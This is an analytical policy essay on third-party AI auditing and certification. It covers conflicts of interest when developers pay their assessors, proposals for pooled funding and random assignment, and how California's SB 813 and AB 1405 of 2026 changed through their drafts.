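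Certifying people raised several doubts. If experienced practitioners don't bother with certificates, having one could become a sign of inexperience. Clients may be unable to tell demanding certificates from those that "just look nice", in the words of an interviewee who was invested in certification. Skills also go out of date. Another interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A general certificate could also do harm if it led its holder to approve a medical or financial system without knowing enough about medicine or finance. Groves and colleagues still supported certification, but in separate modules for different skills and industries.

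Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees had their own interests. The doubts are more persuasive than the enthusiasm, because some came from people who stood to gain from certification. The British plan deals with part of the problem by defining the skills before certifying anyone, but it leaves open who will run the certificate. One interested party is BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, which has called for a register of practitioners and already offers its own certificate in building AI ethically.

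### Whether governments could do the work themselves

Hadfield and Clark argue for private regulators partly because governments have difficulty matching technology companies' salaries. They also think that even excellent government engineers would lack the incentives and financial backing to invent new tools. In 2017, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the entire budget of America's National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare its clients a separate assessment in each one. Governments have found it hard to agree on common rules. For example, an attempt to harmonise medical device regulation began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

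A market would reduce the need for public expertise but not remove it. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. This would help little with the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies build. The government would also have to understand the tests well enough to recognise a bad one, and a legislature that will not pay for a public regulator may not pay for this supervision either. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite Boeing as a warning. America's aviation regulator relied heavily on the company to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported weak oversight before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

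Governments can also move faster than the argument implies. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. Nobody yet knows how the tests affect the quality of the models. Hadfield and Clark think one-party rule may help explain China's speed, but Britain, a democracy, created a public institute to evaluate advanced models in 2023. The case for private assessors therefore seems stronger for products such as hiring software, which thousands of organisations use, than for the few most powerful models.

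### What assessors know

People who write rules need to know which tests work, how long they take and how a company might cheat. Hadfield and Clark expect a market to supply this knowledge. An engineer who understands how driverless cars fail could leave a car maker and earn a living by regulating the industry. Private regulators would also profit from noticing problems that companies and officials might prefer to ignore.

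But assessors currently often lack the relevant information. The UK government found that clients withhold it to protect trade secrets, or because they do not know what an assessor needs. Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation themselves, cite reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to models and allowed them very little time. They also warn that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about risk. Hiring developers' engineers would give evaluators more knowledge but could make this problem worse.

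Assessors' advice may also reflect what they are good at. Kalkar and colleagues argue that most American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from advanced models and neglect what happens when employers and public services use AI. They would let verifiers decide how to test a system but have lawmakers decide which risks require a test. Ohio's House Bill 628, introduced in December 2025, would instead let each verifier choose which risks to assess. A legislature can learn a lot about testing from assessors without letting them choose the risks.

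### Criteria that others can check

A published criterion has advantages that a general duty to use AI responsibly lacks. It lets someone else repeat the assessment, allows a regulator to compare two products, and gives an assessed company something definite to dispute. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that standards let auditors know exactly what to look for and let companies know what to provide.

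Supporters of private assurance disagree about what to measure. The UK government presents BSI's audits, which follow the ISO/IEC 24027 standard on bias, as an example of consistent and repeatable work. Hadfield and Clark cite the same standard as an example of engineers deciding something they should not. They argue that discrimination is a legal question, which courts settle by examining the circumstances as well as the statistics, and that a standards committee is not accountable to the public for its answer. The UK government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

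Criteria for a company's procedures have a different weakness. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company can meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Anyone can verify that such a company has a risk assessment, but the certificate does not show whether the assessment was any good. Published criteria make it easier to catch an assessor who skips a test, but they don't help much if the test itself is poor.

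### Reputation as a reason to be strict

An assessor that approves a dangerous product may lose the trust that makes its approval worth buying. Fathom predicts that competition among verifiers will lead to a "race to the top" in evaluation quality. Competition can have this effect when the people who rely on assessments can recognise good ones and are free to ignore bad ones, as with Partnoy's hypothetical meat grader before the government made its grades compulsory.

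AI assessors would often work under less favourable conditions. A weak test for biological weapons risk may go unnoticed if nobody tries to misuse the model. If the law also gives the same protection to every developer approved by a licensed verifier, developers have little reason to pay more for the most respected verifier. Hadfield and Clark do not rely on reputation to keep regulators strict. They cite credit rating agencies as an example of what can happen without public oversight, and note that American law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes.

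An insurer has a more direct reason to be careful, because it pays when it misjudges a risk. Tomei and colleagues point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers charge companies with good security less and may refuse to cover those without it. They admit that AI is harder to insure. Its workings are often opaque, the law on liability is unsettled, and many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm that nobody can claim for.

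Other assessors lose money from a bad assessment only if customers hear of it and go elsewhere. Under the client-pays model, some customers may prefer an assessor known to be lenient.

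## The view that assessors must first be freed from the companies they assess

If companies can pick a lenient assessor, a law that requires assessment may mainly bring work to lenient assessors. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want outside assessment on terms the assessed company doesn't set. The strictest version of their view is that assessment is worth requiring only if someone other than that company controls the money, the choice of assessor, access to the system or publication of the results. They disagree about which of these matters most and how much has to change before a requirement does any good.

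### How a client can influence the result

The most familiar problem is that assessors depend on money from the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Many AI assessors are small and may rely on regular contracts from one developer. Assessors who used to work for a developer may also own shares in it that they cannot yet sell.

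A developer that chooses its own assessor can bias the result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous flaw and each assessor has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. A developer that hires an assessor at random gets a clean report 30 per cent of the time. If it asks three for a preliminary opinion and hires the most favourable, it gets a clean report 66 per cent of the time, provided the three err independently. Paying assessors from a neutral fund would not remove this bias if the developer could still choose among them.

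An assessor with no commercial reason to be lenient can still fail for lack of information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked for data on an algorithm that the state's unemployment agency used. The agency depended on an outside software company for the data, and failed to supply credible, complete records on time. The client may also limit what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

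### Pooling the money and assigning the work

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Assessors would rotate between developers after a set period.

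The plan has two weaknesses. First, it relies on developers to join, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money. A developer that received a harsh report could stop contributing. Second, the fund would replace only assessment fees, whereas Andersen's conflict of interest at Enron came largely from consulting. An assessor could still hope to sell advice to a developer that the fund had sent it to examine.

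The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees and could not choose their auditors, though they could still leave.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would require companies to pay for assessments in advance, with fees that reflect the complexity of the assessment. One public or independent body would decide which assessors qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay them. Assessors would bid by submitting a plan of the tests they intend to run. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing costs. The company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked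 a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

The assessor would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures, since that would reward exaggeration. It could not sell the same company advice on fixing the problems. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat assessments, which neither the company nor the original assessor could veto. Kalkar and colleagues' own organisations might qualify for some of this work, or for the fund's grants to new assessors, but most of these rules would restrict assessors as much as developers.

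Parts of this design have precedents. Since 2002, American public companies have had to help pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. The board shows that compulsory fees can work, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so it is not a precedent for a central body assigning audits. Drug companies help pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews and cannot choose another reviewer, but the reviewer is a public agency. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to examine a financial firm at the firm's expense. This is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want, but the authority does it in particular cases rather than to assess a whole industry routinely.

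### Safeguards that leave the client paying

Brundage and colleagues propose less drastic measures. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. A non-profit modelled on the accounting board would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers should "urgently" explore ways to make auditors depend less on the companies they audit, but their plan is not conditional on finding one. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which all supply assessments and would have to follow such rules.

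These terms would make conflicts visible and remove some of the worst ones, but every auditor would still want a repeat contract and would have to disclose that interest.

Another approach is to hold assessors liable when they are wrong. Legal scholars call auditors and credit rating agencies gatekeepers, because they can keep a company out of a market by withholding their approval. Some scholars, including Partnoy, want financial gatekeepers to be strictly liable, perhaps up to a cap, meaning they would pay for a bad approval even if they had been careful. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, argues that this proposal does not transfer to AI. Financial auditors work within settled rules, while the law and standards for AI are still changing. Without agreed criteria, a court would often struggle to determine what a correct assessment would have found.

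Most AI assessments are also optional, as Langenbucher points out, so a gatekeeper that refuses its approval has less power over the client. Strict liability could make this worse. Suppose an assessor charges $1 million and faces a one in 500 chance of having to pay for $1 billion of harm. Its expected liability is $2 million, twice its fee. It would have to raise its price or turn the work down, and the client could go without an assessment. A cap on liability would make the work affordable but would also give the assessor less reason to be careful.

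Langenbucher would instead rely on accreditation and transparency. Assessors would have to meet rules like those for notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU safety law. Notified bodies must be independent of the company they certify, take no direct part in designing the product, and carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. Assessors would publish general information about their methods and a short certificate or score for each client. Each client would need something like an audit committee, the group of directors that deals with a company's financial auditors, but with the skills to connect legal and technical questions. Such a committee could stop a manager from privately pressing an assessor, but it would do less if the whole company wanted a lenient result.

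### A developer's proposal and its own contracts

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, recommends much of what the independent researchers want. Governments would fund evaluators or arrange a common industry fund. Evaluators would disclose their income, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. A public agency could rate them, perhaps on the rigour of their published reasoning, and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. Each evaluator would review the developer's risk report, including whether the developer had good reasons for what it removed from the public version. Eventually, a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

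Random assignment would solve the problem of the three preliminary opinions, but Anthropic presents it as an option. The basic requirement in its proposal is that a developer "engage" at least one qualified evaluator, starting within six months of the law, so developers could still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since a common fund would make its competitors share the cost of evaluation. However, the proposal does not look like an attempt to burden start-ups, because it would apply only to developers with very large models and either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

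Anthropic has not yet been able to follow its own advice on funding. In September 2026 it announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though the company says pooled or government money would be better but does not exist yet. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie had in mind, although this money also pays for building capacity.

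Accenture is Anthropic's customer as well as its supplier, and Stanciuc reports that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is also big enough to survive losing the contract, while a small assessor might not be. But Langenbucher notes that individuals within a gatekeeping firm can gain from a reputation for accommodating clients, regardless of what the firm has at stake. The staff who run the Anthropic contract may care about it much more than Accenture's shareholders do.

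Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR, a non-profit, and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Some power to remove findings is hard to avoid, because a report could help someone steal or misuse a model, but it lets the company with the most to lose from a finding decide whether that finding is sensitive.

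Kalkar and colleagues propose a solution to this problem as it affects access. The assessor would list the evidence it needs, the company could propose an alternative, and a neutral authority would make a binding decision. If evidence were still missing, the assessor could report that it could not reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. They are more cautious about publication. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limitations. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators publish more, since it restricts only confidential information.

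| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who sets the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie | Developers, through a common fund | The fund | The fund, with outside advice |
| Federation of American Scientists | Companies that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | Federal accreditation sets standards for auditors |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Companies, through compulsory fees | The fund administrator | Lawmakers choose the risks; standards bodies set the requirements |
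| Anthropic | Government or a common fund, once either exists | The developer, or random assignment | The law names the risks; evaluators review the developer's report |
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, until a better model is ready | The developer, on standard terms | Auditors choose the measures, under an overseer's standards |

### Independent answers to the wrong question

The last column of the table matters because an assessor can be independent and still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

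Proposals for advanced models can have the same fault. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even a fully independent evaluator applying that threshold would have little basis for reporting a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

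### Too few assessors and too few clients

Opponents of audit requirements say that hardly anyone can do the work. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They complained that it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct and the resources for complex audits. The committee instead concluded from the letter that California needed a framework for deciding who may audit and how.

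The trade groups have an obvious interest in delay, but supporters of independent assessment also describe a shortage of assessors. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Stricter independence rules would shrink it further. If people had to wait a year or two before moving from a developer to an assessor, assessors could not hire them while their knowledge was most up to date. Assigning assessors at random achieves little if only two organisations can test for a particular risk.

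This objection is stronger against requiring many assessments quickly than against changing who pays for them. The six METR employees could do the same work if a fund paid them. But Kalkar and colleagues' full design also needs people to approve assessors, assign work, test methods and settle disputes, and many of the bodies that would employ them do not exist. A government with few experts might do better to start with a fund and random assignment and add the other bodies later. Kalkar and colleagues recommend introducing requirements in stages as methods improve.

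The shortage of clients is harder to fix. A common safeguard limits how much of an assessor's income can come from any one client. An assessor that worked equally for five developers would get 20 per cent of its income from each, which would break a 10 per cent limit. It could comply by selling other services or working in other industries. Large consultancies already do this, so a strict limit could favour them over specialists, even though they have more to sell to the companies they assess.

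If a common fund is the assessor's only client for this work, the assessor depends on the fund, which should have no reason to prefer a lenient report. That holds only if developers cannot punish the fund. If five developers contributed equally to a voluntary fund, one departure would cut its income by a fifth, and its managers would know this when they chose an assessor. Compulsory fees remove most of that pressure, which is a strong reason to prefer Kalkar and colleagues' version to the two versions that companies may leave.

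### Pressure from governments

A compulsory fund needs a law and someone to appoint the people who run it. The Federation of American Scientists expects partisan influence on federal agencies to grow after two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, that limit the agencies' independence and expertise. It concludes that private auditors should do the testing under government oversight. This would make it harder for a politician to dictate a test result, but a federal clearinghouse would still accredit the auditors and choose among them. An administration that wanted to favour one developer or disadvantage another could try to influence either decision.

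Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that approves assessors may need protection from political changes, budget cuts and government salary limits, and that it could be outside government. Splitting the power to appoint its members would also help. In July 2026, a draft of California's SB 813 gave the governor most of the appointments to a proposed standards commission. The campaign group Encode objected, and the bill's author agreed to let each house of the legislature appoint one member. With these protections, influencing an assessment would take the cooperation of several people, some of them in public view, whereas under the client-pays model a developer can hire a different assessor. They still don't guarantee neutrality.

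### Three questions that divide the views

Supporters of the three views differ over values, such as how far to trust companies and governments, and predict different answers to three questions of fact.

The views differ on whether and how vendors change the text of rules. People who fear capture expect that once vendors get involved, drafts will move towards the products they sell and towards limits on who may supply them. Supporters of a commercial market also expect vendors to have influence, but mainly by making vague duties precise enough to check. Those who put independence first would predict that laws require assessments but let the client pay for and choose the assessor, because that arrangement suits most vendors and most developers. Anthropic's framework is a partial exception.

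The views also differ on whether the products that rules require reduce harm. On the capture view, audits or flagged images should increase while injuries and unfair decisions change little, although Peltzman's milder version allows for some benefit. Hadfield and Clark would expect harm to fall where a government measures outcomes and removes poor assessors. If independence matters most, whether the same kind of audit reduces harm should depend on how assessors are chosen and paid. If well-funded, independent assessments also made no difference, that would count against this view and suggest that the tests themselves are poor.

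The remaining question is whether payment by the client changes the findings. Supporters of independence predict that assessors will report problems more accurately when a neutral body assigns and pays them. Economists have tested this prediction with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Supporters of a commercial market should expect only a small difference if government checks or assessors' fear for their reputation already deter leniency. The capture view also predicts lenient findings for paying clients, but it implies that changing who pays would solve only half the problem, because assessors paid by a neutral fund would still earn more if the law required more assessments, and could still lobby for unnecessary ones.

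## Who shaped the American AI audit laws of 2026

California is the easiest place to check whether vendors change the text of rules, because its legislature publishes every draft of a bill along with committee analyses. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI assessors. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) requires a state agency to designate independent verification organizations, and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to buy an assessment. Both bills had quite different terms when they were introduced in early 2025. The drafts show how each amendment helped or hurt the firms that hoped to sell the work, but less often show who asked for it.

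### SB 813 as its sponsor first backed it

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. A month later he replaced the whole text with a scheme for certifying AI. Private organisations would apply to California's Attorney General with a plan for keeping the risks of AI acceptably low. Approved organisations could certify AI models and applications, and would have to reapply after three years. The bill called these organisations multistakeholder regulatory organizations, and later drafts called them independent verification organizations.

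Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, had "hopes of becoming" one of these certifiers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2025. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. The bill would have required the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier. A coalition of three advocacy groups doubted that any organisation in the country could meet the requirements, "other than perhaps the sponsor".

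A certificate would have been very valuable because it protected against lawsuits over injuries and damaged property. Anyone sued could have defeated the claim by showing that the AI system was certified at the time, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The committee called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the company or the developer. The only penalty in the bill would have been that the certifier might lose its designation.

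The checks on certifiers were weak. Each certifier would audit its own independence every year, covering its board, funding, resources and the role it gave to civil society, and send the results to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could not change a certifier's plan. A certifier could also design its plan for one part of the AI market and certify products in another. The committee warned that certifiers competing for business would have reason to lower their standards.

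This version fits the capture view well. Fathom, a prospective vendor, sponsored a bill that would have made its product valuable, limited who could supply it, and probably put Fathom among the few that qualified. The evidence is unusually direct because much of it comes from what Fathom told the committee. But Fathom may have sincerely believed that expert certifiers would make AI safer. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill for that reason, arguing that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate it.

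### What the amendments took away

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the assessors | Effect of an assessment in court | Rule on assessors' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeats most injury and damage claims | Assessors audit themselves |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Court presumes the developer was careful, unless evidence shows otherwise | Assessors audit themselves, under the Attorney General's conflict rules |
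| January 2026 | New state commission | None specified | Commission considers independence from the AI industry |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Commission considers how assessors manage conflicts |
| 24 August 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | No financial, operational or management dependence on the client |
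| 26 August 2026 (signed 9 September) | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Client may pay market rates, but not according to the result |

Objections to the legal shield led to the May 2025 amendments. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people with injury claims, opposed the shield, and the three advocacy groups asked McNerney to remove it. The Judiciary Committee's staff agreed with much of their criticism and presented the amendments as a response to it. The amendments weakened the shield but did not remove it. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could have brought evidence that it had not. The presumption also covered only developers, so the company with the self-driving cars would have lost its protection. Certifiers would still have audited themselves,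 and the Attorney General still could not have changed their plans.

The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that month. When it returned in January 2026, McNerney had removed the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a new commission. No other draft did more to separate the people who chose the assessors from those with a financial interest. Commission members could not work for AI companies or hold shares in them directly, and would have to wait a year before taking a job with an organisation they had designated.

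The legislature's published history of SB 813 does not record who persuaded McNerney to drop the presumption. The advocacy groups had asked for this in writing and may well have influenced him, but the only evidence is that the change followed their request. By July they were no longer on the Assembly's list of opponents. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, stayed opposed. Dropping the presumption had removed developers' main reason to volunteer, and in January TechNet had complained that the new version "lacks clear incentives".

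A June 2026 rewrite gave the commission two sets of standards to develop, one for AI systems' compliance with state law and a higher one to identify systems that went substantially further. Only designated verifiers, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "super-auditors", would apply the higher standards. The rewrite also gave two of the commission's seven seats to companies that develop or use AI, and dropped January's restrictions on members' jobs and shares. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained in April 2025 that the original scheme left industry out. Here too, the only evidence that the complaint led to the change is the order of events.

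On 24 August McNerney dropped the proposed commission and both sets of standards. The Government Operations Agency would instead consider existing standards, with advice from working groups. The Chamber had argued that a seven-person commission could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected running costs in the tens of millions of dollars, and the state's technology department worried about duplicating its work under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for developers of advanced models. Cost and expertise are both good explanations for the change, so it would be wrong to credit the Chamber alone.

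### Two days in August

The 24 August draft also contained the bill's strictest rule on verifiers' finances, which barred them from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the companies they assessed. Two days later McNerney deleted the word "financial" and added a sentence allowing verifiers to accept payment from those companies at "reasonable market rates". The payment cannot depend on the result of the assessment.

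Suppose an evaluator earns $9 million of its $10 million annual income from one developer. The earlier wording would probably have disqualified it, but under the later wording it could qualify if the developer had no control over its work and the agency accepted its safeguards against conflicts of interest. Even with a ban on paying for a favourable result, the evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer, because it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

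The official analyses do not record who asked for the later wording. Most vendors and developers would prefer it, as people who put independence first would predict, but that does not prove that either group requested it. The change also had a practical reason. If the agency had read the earlier wording as a ban on client payment, few organisations could have qualified, because California had not created a fund to pay them. The legislature could have limited the share of an organisation's income that comes from one client, but did not. The agency might still do so when it writes the criteria.

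Neither house held a committee hearing on the final text. On 30 August the Assembly passed it 67 to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes 37 to 0. Late amendments are common at the end of a legislative session, but they leave outsiders little time to ask where a new sentence came from.

The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. Applicants must describe their qualifications and methods. Once designated, they must report each year on their methods and on changes in funding that affect their independence. The agency must consult AI companies, auditors, consumer groups and others, and must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

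If someone sues a developer over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence and may help the developer. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, feared that this would make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". A jury that hears one developer describe its audit may well wonder why another had none. This pressure would create some demand for assessors, though much less than the immunity Fathom originally supported would have.

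Fathom backed the bill to the end, although amendments had removed most of what would have made designation profitable. The amended bill kept the idea of verifiers with official status, which a legislator would probably not have taken up in this form without a sponsor. Fathom therefore influenced what the legislature discussed but could not protect its preferred terms once trial lawyers, consumer groups and technology companies all objected. Some other supporters were vendors, including Eticas, which sells audits of algorithms and endorsed the bill before the July hearing.

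### AB 1405 and the accountants

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. Its 2025 drafts required auditors to enrol with the state before doing any AI audit required by state law. The bill passed the Assembly 62 to 4 in June 2025, then stalled in a Senate committee for a year. On 25 August 2026, the day between SB 813's last two amendments, Bauer-Kahan replaced most of the bill's text.

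From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The new definition covers any audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law, and appears to include audits that a company buys voluntarily. If a chatbot company hired someone to check whether its procedures for suicidal users met California law, that auditor would have to register, even though no law required the audit. The 2025 drafts would not have covered this case.

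To register, auditors must list any certificates they hold, describe their methods and the standards they use, and pay an annual fee, but they don't have to pass a test of competence. The Government Operations Agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules. It estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the fees cannot exceed the reasonable costs. If fees covered $5 million of that, each auditor would pay $5,000 if there were 1,000 of them, but $50,000 if there were only 100, which a large firm could easily afford and a two-person firm might not.

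The August text also gives accountants their own way to comply. They must register like other auditors, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements on audit reports and independence if they follow their profession's rules. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), those rules include the state's accountancy law, as well as the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and its standards for reporting on other people's claims. Other auditors answer directly to the agency, but if it finds that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants.

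This is a limited loophole because accountants must still follow their profession's rules. They need a licence, which they can lose, and the AICPA's code has its own requirements on independence and competence. Adding a second, overlapping set of rules would raise costs and might not improve their work.

The arrangement still gives accountants two advantages. They can use their existing procedures, while a start-up must build its procedures around the new law. They also get some protection from stricter rules in future, because accountants who follow the AICPA's code will count as meeting any further standards the agency adopts on independence and competence. If the agency later barred auditors from earning more than a tenth of their income from one client, for example, accountants could probably continue under the AICPA's rules. An accountancy licence is also weak evidence that its holder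 can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one.

Accountants gained and then lost a place in SB 813. The June 2026 draft gave a seat on the proposed commission to the president of the California Board of Accountancy, which regulates the profession. In July that seat went instead to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and had experience of AI assurance. No other kind of assessor had a reserved seat. The July amendments also required the commission to consult accountants, which the June draft had only allowed, and to evaluate standards from professional accountancy bodies. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission, including the accountant's seat. Two days later, further amendments removed the specific mention of accountants among those the agency should consult.

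The Assembly committee's only explanation for the change to the seat was "stakeholder feedback". The official analyses of AB 1405's August amendments do not name anyone who asked for the accountants' exemption either. The exemption cites the AICPA's rules so precisely that someone familiar with the profession probably helped to draft it, but that could have been a legislative lawyer or the accountancy board. CalMatters lists the board as an opponent of AB 1405 but gives no date, and the board is not on the Senate's list of opponents from 25 August, when the exemption appeared. The board may have dropped its opposition because the new text left it in charge of disciplining accountants, but the only evidence is again the order of events.

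At least one vendor, A-LIGN, publicly supported AB 1405. It sells cybersecurity audits, including the accountants' reports known as SOC 2. Registration would protect it from unregistered competitors, and the exemption would let it rely on professional rules that its accountants already follow. It therefore has an interest in the result, but its support does not show that it suggested any of the wording.

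### Looser and tighter rules for auditors

The August amendments weakened AB 1405's limit on auditors who go to work for their clients. The 2025 drafts would have banned an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The law bans individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could ask the client for a job as soon as the audit ends, and one who hopes to do so has a reason to keep the client happy during the audit, even without discussing a job.

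Bauer-Kahan also narrowed the limit on moves in the other direction. The drafts barred auditors from assessing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The law keeps this 12-month wait only for people whose former job gave them a material part in whatever the audit examines. A developer's former marketing manager could now join an audit of its safety procedures straight away, but a former safety manager would have to wait.

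The looser rules help auditing firms recruit and help developers hire people who know how audits work. The legislature's analyses do not explain the change or name anyone who wanted it. One possible reason is that California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking a job, and the earlier drafts needed an exception to that law. Another is the shortage of qualified people.

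Other changes made the bill stricter. Auditors may no longer assess a system or control that they materially helped to design, build or run. This addresses the conflict of interest when a firm audits the results of advice it sold. Accountants would follow their own profession's version of the rule. Audit reports must also say what the auditor could not examine and where the client failed to provide enough evidence or access. A company could still withhold records, and the law does not require it to publish the report.

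A reasonable fee for an auditor does not count as a conflict of interest, so AB 1405 and SB 813 both allow auditors to be paid by the clients they audit.

### The mandates that California dropped

Audit vendors do not seem to have written California's laws, since they would presumably have started by making audits compulsory. Legislators tried this several times and usually gave up. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. SB 243 would have required regular audits of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Both became law in 2025 without the audits. SB 503, on bias in medical AI, also lost its audit requirement. AB 1064, on children's chatbots, included audits in one version, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

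In July 2026, two new bills on companion chatbots and AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as employment, still called for annual audits. When the legislature held its final votes on SB 813 and AB 1405 at the end of August, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the state had not yet enacted a law requiring independent AI audits.

The dropped mandates are good evidence that vendors had limited power in California. Vendors would have made more money from a compulsory annual audit of every large developer than from an official list that developers can ignore. Developers and their trade groups had more to gain from removing the mandates, although the committee's summary does not record who got each one removed. Some legislators may simply have doubted that anyone could do the audits well.

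The two laws could still make compulsory audits easier to introduce. Senate staff described AB 1405 as a way to identify reliable auditors in case a future law required them. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, thought companies would soon need help finding auditors because of forthcoming privacy rules. Once the state has a register, opponents of compulsory audits will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them.

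### The argument that mandates are premature

That argument had been the technology industry's main objection. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups said auditors needed agreed standards, proof of expertise, a duty of confidentiality, and legal consequences for misconduct. Without these, a company could pay for an audit and learn little from it, and the public might trust the result too much.

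The Assembly committee that concluded California needed such a framework was not neutral, because its chair, Bauer-Kahan, was the author of the bill that the letter opposed. But its conclusion points to a difficulty in the industry's position. The same groups said that California could not require audits because auditors lacked a framework, and then opposed two bills that would have started to provide one.

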